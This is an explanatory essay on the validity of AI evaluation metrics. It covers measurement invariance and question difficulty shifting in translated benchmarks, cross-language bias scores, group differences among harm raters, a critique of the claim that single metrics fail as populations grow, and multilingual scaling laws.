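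To test for invariance, psychologists usually assume a simple model for each item and compare its parameters between groups:

score on item = α + λ × trait + error

Here α is the score at a trait level of zero, and the loading λ is how much the score rises with the trait. Researchers can then test weaker forms of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Form | What must be the same in both groups | What evaluators can then compare |
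|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | Only the general structure of the test |
| Metric | Also λ | The size of differences and improvements |
| Scalar | Also α | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the spread of the errors | The spread of scores, too |

Suppose the score is 20 + 10 × trait in group A and 10 + 10 × trait in group B. Metric invariance holds but scalar invariance doesn't. Members of B score 10 points lower than members of A with the same level of the trait, so comparing the groups' average scores would be misleading. But a one-unit increase in the trait adds 10 points in both groups, so an evaluator can still tell which group gained more. If it added 5 points in group B instead, a change that helped both groups equally would appear to help A twice as much.

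### People, models and languages

In most psychological research, the groups consist of people who take the test. In AI evaluation, models usually take the test, so it is less obvious what the groups are.

Sühr and colleagues mainly study comparisons between people and models. Respondents to a personality questionnaire rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5, and the scoring reverses some of the answers. If half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across five traits, so the model would appear to have an ordinary personality even though it gave the same answer to every question. Earlier research found a similar pattern in models trained to follow instructions.

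When a metric is based on people's behaviour, the populations being compared are again groups of people. Acceptance rate is one such metric, and it seemed to mean something different for Indian and American writers.

Psychologists use the term differential item functioning (DIF) when a test item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. With a translated benchmark, the groups are the same models tested in different languages. They may still differ in ability, because a model can be worse at maths in Swahili than in English. If every question is harder in Swahili by the same amount, the scores can't show whether the models are weaker in Swahili or the translation made the test harder. They can only show which questions became harder or easier relative to the others.

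### Questions that shift in translation

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for differential item functioning (DIF) in two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 grade-school maths problems in eleven languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 multiple-choice questions in seven. They tested about 100 models on each, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and collected 568,900 responses. They fitted item response models separately for each language to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

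To see whether the languages ranked the questions similarly, they used Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. It has a simple relation to the average rank correlation between pairs of languages, where m is the number of languages:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

On MGSM, W was 0.54 for difficulty, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.50, so a question that was hard in one language tended to be hard in another, with many exceptions. For discrimination, W was only 0.19, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.10. Noisy estimates can't explain such a low figure, because discrimination estimates from two separate halves of the models correlated at 0.61 within a language.

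European languages agreed with one another particularly well, so Dhar and colleagues checked whether these languages were raising the overall figure for difficulty. When they removed the Indo-European languages, W rose slightly, from 0.544 to 0.560, and they concluded that the agreement did not depend on this cluster. But W tends to be higher when fewer rankings are compared. By the formula above, the average correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on MMLU, so the remaining languages still agree, but less than the full set does.

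The test for DIF starts by choosing anchor items, questions that the evaluator assumes work the same way in every language. Dhar and colleagues chose the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least. For each of the others, they estimated how far its difficulty had moved beyond the general change:

shift = (difficulty in the other language − difficulty in English) − (average of the same difference for the anchors)

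Suppose the anchors are on average 1 unit harder in Swahili than in English, and another question is 2.5 units harder. Its shift is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Consider a model that would have a 50% chance of answering the question correctly in Swahili if the question had become harder only by as much as the anchors. With the shift, its chance is only about 18%, since σ(−1.5) is about 0.18.

On average, 48% of the MGSM questions tested had shifted significantly relative to English. If the anchors are stable, this is about 36% of the whole benchmark. On MMLU the average was 32%, with a range from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. With both benchmarks pooled, the flagged questions had shifted enough to change a model's chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points.

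These shares are probably too high, because the test treats each model as separate evidence. As Sühr and colleagues note, many models on the leaderboard that supplied them derive from a few base models. A significant shift may come from a bad translation or from a real weakness in the models, such as failing to interpret a Swahili word that the question depends on. Someone who speaks both languages has to read the flagged questions to tell which. If translation made all the questions harder by the same amount, the anchors would shift too, and the test would not detect the change.

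Science and technology questions had the highest rate of differential item functioning (DIF) on MMLU, at 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities. Yet the order of difficulty was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects. When questions differ widely in difficulty, some can become considerably harder or easier in another language without changing the order. A similar order of difficulty is therefore not enough to show that scores in two languages are comparable.

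Shifts in question difficulty between languages matter less when the goal is only to rank models within one language, because they affect every model taking that version. Dhar and colleagues selected half the questions using difficulty estimates from one language, then ranked new models on those questions in another language. The median rank correlation with the full test in that second language was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU.

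### What translated tests measure

Other research also suggests that translation disturbs comparisons between languages more than comparisons between models. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, tested eleven models on questions about local knowledge in 31 languages. Replacing human translations with machine translations hardly changed the order of the models (the correlation was 0.97), but it changed the estimated difficulty of some languages by up to 12 points. A developer who relied on machine translation could choose the right model but badly misjudge how well it serves speakers of a particular language.

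Even a perfect translation of a test keeps the content of the original. In *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), annotators reviewed 2,850 English MMLU questions and judged that 28% required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of the questions tagged with a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Most of those that required knowledge of Western culture were about the United States. A question about American law is a valid test of knowledge of American law in any language, but it isn't evidence of how well a model would serve someone in Nairobi.

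Singh and colleagues also compared how 14 models ranked on all the annotated questions with how they ranked on the culturally sensitive questions and on the others. The sensitive questions moved an average of 5.7 models per language, and the others moved 3.4. This difference is less informative than it looks, because the other questions make up 72% of the full set and their ranking is bound to resemble it. The two groups also differ in subject, with 56% of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities and 45% of the others from science and technology. A model that is good at history could therefore move up on the sensitive questions without knowing more about any culture.

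Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, found that sensitive MMLU questions ranked 29 models in nearly the same order as the other MMLU questions did. The models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, which makes agreement more likely, because almost any test will separate the largest from the smallest. They mainly tested whether translated MMLU can replace tests written in the local language, by comparing it with seven such tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models two tests order differently.

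| Local test | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU | Pairs of models in opposite order (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 6% |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 6% |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 8% |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 9% |
| Open questions about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 25% |

A translated test can still be useful when the local questions depend on culture. Translated MMLU ranks the models much as the Danish questions do, even though the researchers estimate that more than 95% of the Danish questions are culturally sensitive. Agreement is lowest for the open questions about Sweden, but this could be due to their format, since they are the only ones without answer options.

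Strong models do well on most tests, so Thellmann and colleagues also checked whether a model's score on a translated test adds anything to what its size and its reading ability in the language already predict. The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores on the Swedish exams and a further 2.4% on the Estonian exams. For the questions about Sweden, it explained a further 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers call the result for the questions about Sweden null and the Estonian result robust, which describes how certain the results are, not how large. The Estonian increase is small because model size and reading ability already explained 95% of the variation.

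Even a test written in the local language, rather than translated into it, may not reflect what users want. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmark scores with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 0.68 for a test written in Chinese, and 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU. But *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a slight to moderate negative correlation between the Arena's ratings and scores on INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions. It argues that such benchmarks measure reasoning and factual recall, and that models reason in English whatever language they are asked in. The Arena's votes are an imperfect standard, but the result suggests that a knowledge test can fail to measure language ability even when its questions are written locally.

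### A lower bias score in Hindi

Translation can also change what a safety score means. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested ten open models on 362 items about stereotypes, in English and seven other languages. Each item offers a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation of a text. The score compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two, and 0.5 means no preference.

The average score was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language for all ten models. In Hindi it was 0.506. To see how much of the drop came from wording alone, Kumar reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain.

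An average near 0.5 in Hindi doesn't show that the models are less biased in Hindi, because it can hide strong preferences. If a model scores 0.7 on one item and 0.3 on another, the average is 0.5 even though the model strongly prefers one continuation in each. Kumar found that the scores on individual items were about as far from 0.5 in translation as in English. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Rewording an item within Hindi gave a correlation of 0.84, so the Hindi scores were not just noise. The models therefore seem to have consistent preferences in Hindi that differ from their preferences in English. Kumar concludes that we can't use the average to distinguish such a difference in preferences from lower bias.

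### Who disagrees about harm

When people rate a model's output, the results depend partly on who the raters are. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the group that a text targets with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members did to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. An evaluator therefore can't correct outsiders' ratings by raising them all. The ratings alone also don't show whether outsiders misunderstand the texts or have different standards. An evaluator could investigate this by showing both groups the surrounding conversation, because if the gap then closes, it probably came from a misunderstanding.

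Similar differences appear for images. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that women gave AI-generated images higher average scores than men did for harm to themselves and to others.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed eight safety datasets to estimate how much of the variation between raters is explained by group membership. Much as in generalizability theory, it separated the variation in ratings by source. Raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained about 5% of the variation between raters on average. Their cultural zone, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe, also explained about 5%. In six datasets, culture significantly improved predictions even after accounting for demographics.

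Most of the variation is therefore between individuals in the same group. Suppose the difference between two equally large groups accounts for 5% of the variation in raters' strictness, and strictness is normally distributed. A random member of the stricter group would then be stricter than a random member of the other group only about 63% of the time.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, many chosen to be borderline. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The percentages for traits are low partly because they are shares of all the variation, including differences between prompts that no trait of a rater could explain. They therefore don't contradict the 5% that Saakyan and colleagues found,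 which is a share of the variation between raters only.

Annotators' attitudes to a particular text predict their ratings more consistently than their group membership does. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two annotator characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of the data: whether they were fine with seeing the post and whether they thought it should be removed. But these questions are so close to asking whether the post is toxic that they hardly explain why people disagree.

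Small differences between groups can still change an item's label when the majority decides it. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups, according to whether their values are traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. They then looked for items that most people in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. For example, none of eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this criterion, and an evaluator who left out the one group that objected would have labelled them safe.

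Some of that 10% is probably chance. The method accepts groups of only three raters, and it flags an item if two raters in one group vote "unsafe" and none in another do. If a third of the people in each of two groups would call an item unsafe, the groups don't differ, but with three raters from each, the method would still flag the item about 19% of the time. Most items had more raters, which reduces the problem except where opinion is evenly split. With a stricter threshold, the share fell to about 3%.

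### What evaluators can do

If the metric is biased, evaluators can correct translations, replace labels or remove questions that show DIF. Removing every flagged question would make scores more comparable across groups, but the test might cover less of the construct, because some of those questions may test knowledge that matters to one group and is unfamiliar to another. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping both culturally sensitive questions and the others, and reporting scores on them separately.

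Reporting results separately for each group requires more data. In a survey of 2,000 people, a proportion near 50% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. For a group that makes up 5% of the sample, the margin is about 10 points. Dividing people by culture, age and gender at once makes the groups even smaller.

Tests written in each language avoid imported content but are expensive to produce. In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) measured how many questions it took for two small models' scores to stabilize in 16 African languages. The number ranged from 200 to more than 500, and they recommend at least 300. A score of 60% on 300 questions still has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and writing that many for each of the 42 languages in Global MMLU would require 12,600 questions. Separate local tests also have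 no questions in common, so they can't show in which language a model is better. *MultiLoKo* addresses this by translating its local questions into English and its English questions into the other languages, which brings back some of the problems of translation.

Conflicting standards need a different response, because more accurate labels won't resolve them. Developers can use a separate metric for each community to see whether a new filter is better by that community's standard. But the scores then measure different things, so developers can't use them to show that the filter serves both communities equally well. Someone also has to decide where one community ends and another begins, although most disagreement is within groups.

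Modelling individual raters avoids drawing those boundaries. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to particular people significantly improved predictions of their ratings, but left much room for improvement. This approach requires ratings and often personal information from each person, which creates privacy risks. It also replaces a person's judgement with a prediction that may be wrong.

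Using language models to imitate whole groups is cheaper but doesn't yet work reliably. Saakyan and colleagues trained or prompted four fairly small models to predict the verdicts of the four cultural groups. On the one dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labelled everything unsafe. They were somewhat better at finding items that people should review. On a balanced set of safe and culturally sensitive texts, the best model had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms, of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging every text.

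Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluations should report distributions of values instead of single verdicts. For example, an evaluation could report that 60% of people find a post offensive and 40% don't. A content filter would still have to keep or remove the post, unless users could choose their own settings.

The people affected can also help choose the metric. This goes further than hiring them to label data, because they can object to the definition or to what the metric leaves out. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared possible deliveries, and the researchers used their choices to build a model of each participant's priorities. They then combined the models' rankings, using the Borda count, to determine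 where donations should go.

That method lets people disagree about what a good delivery is but doesn't remove the disagreement. Someone must still decide who takes part and how much each vote counts. The Borda count is also as sensitive to added options here as on a leaderboard. Participation takes time, and a large company would have to repeat the process for many products and communities. The method's main advantage is that the people affected can challenge these decisions before the metric is used.

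## The argument that one metric fails as populations grow

A charity can ask its donors and recipients what counts as a good delivery. A company with a billion users will find that much harder, and Diaz and Madaio argue that a single metric becomes less trustworthy as the number of people grows. Their argument has four steps:

1. The way evaluators collect data decides whom an evaluation represents.
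2. Larger evaluation samples contain more subgroups, meaning communities with their own language, culture, identity or needs.
3. Subgroups can need incompatible metrics, because they disagree about what good output is.
4. The risk that a metric misleads therefore grows with the size of the evaluation data.

They conclude that scaling laws, when they rest on data about people, are "at best, incomplete, and may be fundamentally flawed".

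### Who gets into the sample

Good evidence supports the first step. Diaz and Madaio cite a finding that fewer than 20% of Americans used Twitter, and another that social media users tend to be richer, more educated and better with technology than other people. Web crawls miss communities that get their information from the radio, or that use phones without publishing web pages. Collecting more of the same data doesn't fill these gaps, because a larger crawl may just contain more pages by the same kinds of people.

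This is a problem for the second step, because a larger sample includes more groups only if people from those groups can be sampled. Diaz and Madaio therefore assume that every possible user has some chance of appearing in the data. That assumption fits AI companies' stated goal of benefiting everyone, but it doesn't describe the data they have.

### How quickly new groups appear

With random sampling, the chance that a sample includes at least one member of a group is:

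P(at least one member) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the group's share of the population and n is the number of people in the sample. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population has a 9.5% chance of appearing among 100 people, a 63% chance among 1,000, and a chance of over 99.9% among 10,000. If a population has 100 such groups, samples of these sizes will include about 10, 63 and 100 of them on average. Once all 100 are included, sampling more people adds no new groups.

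A larger sample doesn't make the metric worse. The groups were already in the population, and a random sample of 100 people gives the same score on average as a sample of a million, but with more noise. More data also helps evaluators notice a conflict, since a sample of a million includes about 1,000 members of each small group, compared with about ten in a sample of 10,000.

Diaz and Madaio answer that real products don't sample from a fixed population. A product usually spreads from early adopters to people who differ from them, so the set of possible users itself expands:

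first users ⊆ later users ⊆ … ⊆ everyone

This is a much better argument, but it is no longer about sample size. A product may gain hardly any new groups by doubling its users within one city, but many at once by launching in a second country. The number of groups also depends on how finely people are divided. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 possible groups, and most of those divisions will make no difference to any metric.

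### Whether groups rank models differently

The third step is only that groups *can* need incompatible metrics, and the disagreements over offensive posts in the previous section show this. It is harder to say how often such disagreements change which model is better.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Arena's ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A single ranking fitted to all the votes gave the actual winner a probability of 70% or more in only about 10% of cases. The researchers then fitted separate rankings to 388 groups of votes, divided by language, language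 family and task, and many of these predicted their own group's votes far better. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

Much of this could happen even if all voters had the same tastes. Arena tends to pair models of similar strength, so even with a perfect ranking, the higher-ranked model would often have little more than an even chance of winning a vote. Moondra and colleagues also report that roughly 70% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same two models. But if every voter had a 60% chance of choosing model A over model B, 40 of every 100 votes would go to B and offset 40 of the votes for A, so 80% would cancel.

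The good fit within groups is also weaker evidence than it looks. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, which is fewer than the number of models, and the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. With so few votes, a ranking tested this way can fit even random votes well. Language groups produced more sharply separated scores than random groups, which suggests a real difference if the random groups were equally small.

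Five rankings together "covered" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five gives the actual winner a high enough probability. By that rule, two exactly opposite rankings with large gaps between models would cover every vote, even if the votes were random. To show that users fall into a few groups, the researchers would have to pick a ranking for each vote in advance, perhaps from the language of the question, and then predict votes they had not used. They also don't know who cast each vote, so they can't separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.

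*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the same source of votes more cautiously. It keeps 23 models, so that each pair has enough votes, and compares only the four most common languages, English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. It still finds differences in preference. Groups of users probably rank some models differently, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

### How far a majority's metric can be wrong

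Suppose a company updates a model. By their own standards, 80% of users gain 10 points and 20% lose 5. The average gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points. A metric built on the majority's values judges everyone's output by the majority's standard, so it reports a gain of 10. (The calculation assumes that a point is worth the same to both groups, which is itself open to dispute.) In general:

overstatement = minority's share × (majority's gain − minority's gain)

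Here the metric overstates the gain by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. The formula doesn't include the number of users, so if the company grows from a million users to a billion and the shares stay the same, the overstatement is still 3 points, although the number of people who are worse off rises from 200,000 to 200 million. The error grows only if the shares change or the groups' results move further apart.

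| Share of users who lose 5 points | Gain that the metric reports | True average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9.25 |
| 20% | 10 | 7 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 70% | 10 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the people who lose are now the majority, but the company still uses a metric that suited its early users. This could easily happen to a product that starts in California and spreads to the rest of the world. But growth could also bring in people the metric suits, which would shrink the error. As a claim about the average user, the fourth step also has to assume that the metric suits newcomers less well than it suits existing users.

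The argument needs almost no assumptions if it is only about the worst-served group. Adding a group to an evaluation can't raise the lowest result. If each group independently has a 5% chance of a serious conflict with the metric, the chance that at least one group has such a conflict is 40% with 10 groups and 99.4% with 100. Diaz and Madaio are right about this risk, but it doesn't show that a larger model serves most people, or even the worst-served group, worse than a smaller one does.

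### Training data grows, but the test usually doesn't

In a typical scaling experiment, researchers train models on more and more data and test all of them on the same held-out set. The argument's steps about new groups and rising risk concern the evaluation data, which stays fixed in these experiments. A scaling law can therefore be accurate for its test set, and Diaz and Madaio need a separate reason to think the evaluation population grows with the training data.

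They acknowledge that benchmarks have fixed samples, and point to deployed systems, where the number of users and the amount of training data often rise together. But this happens because of how companies expand, and a developer could train on ten times as much data and serve the same customers. The argument is more convincing as a warning against using a curve from one population to promise improvement to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar warning, that scaling laws predict technical metrics and "not end-user value". Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

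Gains from data diminish. Diaz and Madaio describe them as superlinear, but diminishing gains help their argument. Suppose three successive tenfold increases in data raise scores by 10, 5 and 1 points for 80% of the population, and each increase lowers scores by 5 points for the other 20%. The average score then changes by 7, 3 and −0.2 points. As the majority's gains shrink, the minority's steady loss offsets more of them, until the average falls.

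Experiments can test whether more training data causes such losses. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models that match images with text on sets of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs. They repeated the smaller sets so that every model saw 100 billion examples. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion different pairs brought no significant improvement on the usual benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western content. But one model's accuracy at recognising where household photos came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and performance improved more in languages with little data than in languages with a lot.

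The sampling calculation helps explain this. Telugu's share of the data stayed at about 0.036%, but the number of Telugu pairs rose from about 3.6 million to 36 million. Rare groups can therefore gain the most from a larger dataset, which is the opposite of what Diaz and Madaio lead readers to expect. Some problems did not improve with scale. When limited to the labels "male" and "female", the models labeled random images "male" about 85% of the time at every scale. A model that can identify which country a kitchen is in may also still serve people there badly by their own standards, which these tests did not measure.

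### The LAION study

Diaz and Madaio cite *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that harm can increase with data. The researchers tested models that others had trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B, collections of roughly 400 million and 2 billion captioned images from the web. They showed each model standardised photographs of 597 people, and the model divided its probability among eight labels, including "human being", "criminal", "thief" and several animals. The table shows how the probability of "criminal" changed when the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion images.

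| People in the photographs | Larger model design | Smaller model designs |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | +65% | −20% |
| Latino men | +69% | −47% |

Diaz and Madaio report only the increase, whereas *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises the results in both directions. Birhane and colleagues studied 14 models, but only four had trained on the larger collection, and only one of those had the larger design. The increases of 65% and 69% therefore rest on a single model trained on 2 billion images. They concede that a different choice of labels or model design could easily reverse the results, and that they had no control over the batch size or the number of passes through the data.

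Diaz and Madaio also describe the study as an analysis of hateful content in the images and captions. That description better fits an earlier audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), which found that hateful captions became more of a problem in the larger collection. Other work makes the general worry more credible. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes a comparison in which moving to the larger collection doubled models' gender skew. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that dataset size predicts how closely the structure of a model's biases about faces resembles the structure of human biases.

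The study is a good reason to measure harm separately from accuracy, but even a clear-cut result would not show that a metric fails when the evaluated population grows. The photographs and the measure of harm stayed the same while the training data grew, and the study did not compare communities that wanted different metrics. The tasks Diaz and Madaio cite on which larger models did worse, such as answering truthfully, also don't show that a metric fails as the evaluated population grows.

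### The curse of multilinguality

When a model of fixed size learns more languages, it can become worse at each of them because the languages share its limited capacity. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Diaz and Madaio begin their paper with this analogy and suggest that the curse extends to the values of different communities.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that turn informal spellings into standard ones. On average, performance on a language was best when the model learned only two or three languages, and it had fallen by about 40% when the model learned twelve. With the total amount of training data held constant, it fell by about 52%.

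A larger model can largely avoid the problem. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and fitted this formula for the loss in each language:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the size of the model and D the amount of data per language. The other letters are fitted constants. The positive exponent on K means that each added language takes up some of the model's capacity. The negative exponent means that training on one language also helps the model with others, so each needs slightly less data. To serve four times as many languages without reducing performance in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total. That takes about 3.8 times the computation, slightly less than training four separate models like the original.

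*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, but finds that real models fall short of this ideal.

Building larger models would not be a full remedy, because values can conflict as well as compete for capacity. A French sentence and a Swahili sentence don't contradict each other, so a large enough model can handle both. But no model can give a single verdict on the joke about religion that satisfies both communities. Diaz and Madaio add that remedies for the curse depend on a known list of languages and a metric for each, and no such list exists for communities.

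### A model that adapts to each user

A model can usually identify the language of a message and reply in the same one. A capable assistant could adapt to values in a similar way, for example by following religious dietary rules when it suggests recipes to people who keep them. Groups with incompatible preferences could then share one metric: how well each answer suits the person who asked. In the update example, a model that could distinguish the two groups would give the 80% their 10-point gain and keep the old behaviour for everyone else, raising the average by 8 points without making anyone worse off.

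This reply is strong when an answer affects only one person and the model can find out what that person wants. It doesn't help when one output, such as a decision to delete a post, applies to many people.

Evaluators must also judge how well a model adapts to its users. They could ask users for ratings or track behaviour such as accepting a suggestion, but some people rate flattery highly, and the same behaviour can mean different things in different countries. A model that guesses people's values from their language or nationality will often be wrong, because most disagreement is within groups. Someone must also decide when a model should refuse to adapt, for instance to a user who wants help abusing a neighbour, and communities disagree about such limits too.

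An average score for adaptation can also hide worse results for a minority of users. Suppose a model adapts well to 95% of 800 majority users and 70% of 200 others, for an overall score of 90%. If a new version adapts well to 98% of the majority but only 60% of the others, the overall score rises to 90.4%.

### Judging a system by its worst-served group

To avoid this, Diaz and Madaio suggest measuring a system's quality for each group by that group's own values and looking at the lowest result. They connect the idea with the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. In the example, the worst-group result is −5, so the company would at least see the harm. If another update gave the majority 3 points and the minority 2, the first update would still score higher on average (7 against 2.8), but the second would score higher under the worst-group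 rule.

The lowest score among many groups is partly due to chance. Suppose evaluators survey 100 people from each of 50 groups, and exactly 80% of every group is satisfied. Each group's result has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the lowest will be around 71% on average. With 1,000 groups, it will be around 67%. The worst-group score falls as evaluators add groups even if the system serves them all equally well, and evaluators could mistake this drop for evidence supporting the argument about scale. They can guard against this by surveying new people from the lowest-scoring group before drawing conclusions.

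Scores based on different standards also lack a common scale, so the lowest number may not belong to the worst-served group. And some standards don't deserve equal weight because, as Diaz and Madaio recognise, a subgroup's values can be toxic. If a group wants racist output, a safe model will get its lowest score from that group, and developers following the rule would have to give the group what it wants. Someone has to decide whose standards count before calculating the minimum.

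Taken literally, the rule also lets a tiny loss to a tiny group outweigh a large gain for everyone else. It works better as a warning that prompts developers to investigate any group whose result drops below a set level. Even then, they can only check the groups they know about, and some vulnerable communities may not want anyone to collect data about them.

### Smaller, local systems

Methods for settling conflicts over values mostly come from small settings such as town halls and design workshops, and Diaz and Madaio doubt that they would work for a global product. They therefore recommend "more local, small-scale designs", and draw on work in anthropology that treats "non-scalability", a system's resistance to expansion, as desirable. With a local design, a hospital or a language community could choose a metric for its own tool. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale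 Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, summarise the paper as arguing that smaller, localised models may be more effective for specific communities, but the paper contains no experiment comparing local models with large ones.

Experiments by Longpre and colleagues suggest what a local model would need. They compared training a 2-billion-parameter model for one language from scratch with continuing to train an existing multilingual model. Starting from the multilingual model was usually better with less than 144 billion tokens of training, and starting from scratch was better with more than 283 billion. Few communities could supply that much text, since even Hindi and Swahili ran out of fresh data in these experiments. English was also among the five most helpful partner languages for 19 of the 30 languages in one comparison, so a community that trained a model only on its own language would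 often lose that help. Some languages, such as Urdu and Pashto, did worse when trained with any of the others. All these results concern loss, so they can't show which model a community would prefer.

Users of a local system would also disagree with one another. A metric that suits most people in a village can mislead about the rest, by the same formula as before. Each community would have fewer users to test on and would have to find the money and expertise for its own safety checks.

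Moondra and colleagues propose something in between, a small portfolio of models chosen so that most users do well with at least one. They build it by repeatedly adding the model that covers the most votes not yet covered. Six models chosen this way covered twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking. However, this is again coverage in hindsight, and a real user would still need to find the right model.

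The argument depends on how many people a single metric has to serve, and that number can be small even when the model is large. Communities could share one large model, test each update by their own standards, and keep the old version if the new one fails. This would give them much of the benefit of a local system at a lower cost, but only as long as the company that owns the model kept the old version available.

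## What scaling results show about tasks and groups

Sharing one large model makes sense for a community only if larger models serve it better than smaller ones. The usual evidence that they do comes from scaling experiments, which mostly measure loss. But loss can fall without improving performance on the task a community needs, and it can fall faster for one group's language than for another's.

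To compute loss, researchers give a model a text and record the probability it assigns to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability). A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

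### Smooth progress that looks sudden

Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, then:

P(all N tokens correct) = qᴺ

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct, 10 tokens | Whole answer correct, 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% |

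If a test uses only ten-token answers and counts an answer as correct only when every token is right, a model with 0.80 accuracy per token will fail about nine times in ten, while a later model with 0.95 accuracy will succeed more often than not. This all-or-nothing scoring is one explanation for abilities that researchers call emergent, meaning that they seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size.

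Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, worked out this explanation using 24 models from four families. They measured how often the correct token is the model's first choice, which loss doesn't reveal. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.28 may rank it first, or may prefer two other tokens. The share of correct first choices followed a power law, −ln q = C × S^(−α), where S is the size of the model. Substituting this into the formula above gives:

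P(all N tokens correct) = exp(−N × C × S^(−α))

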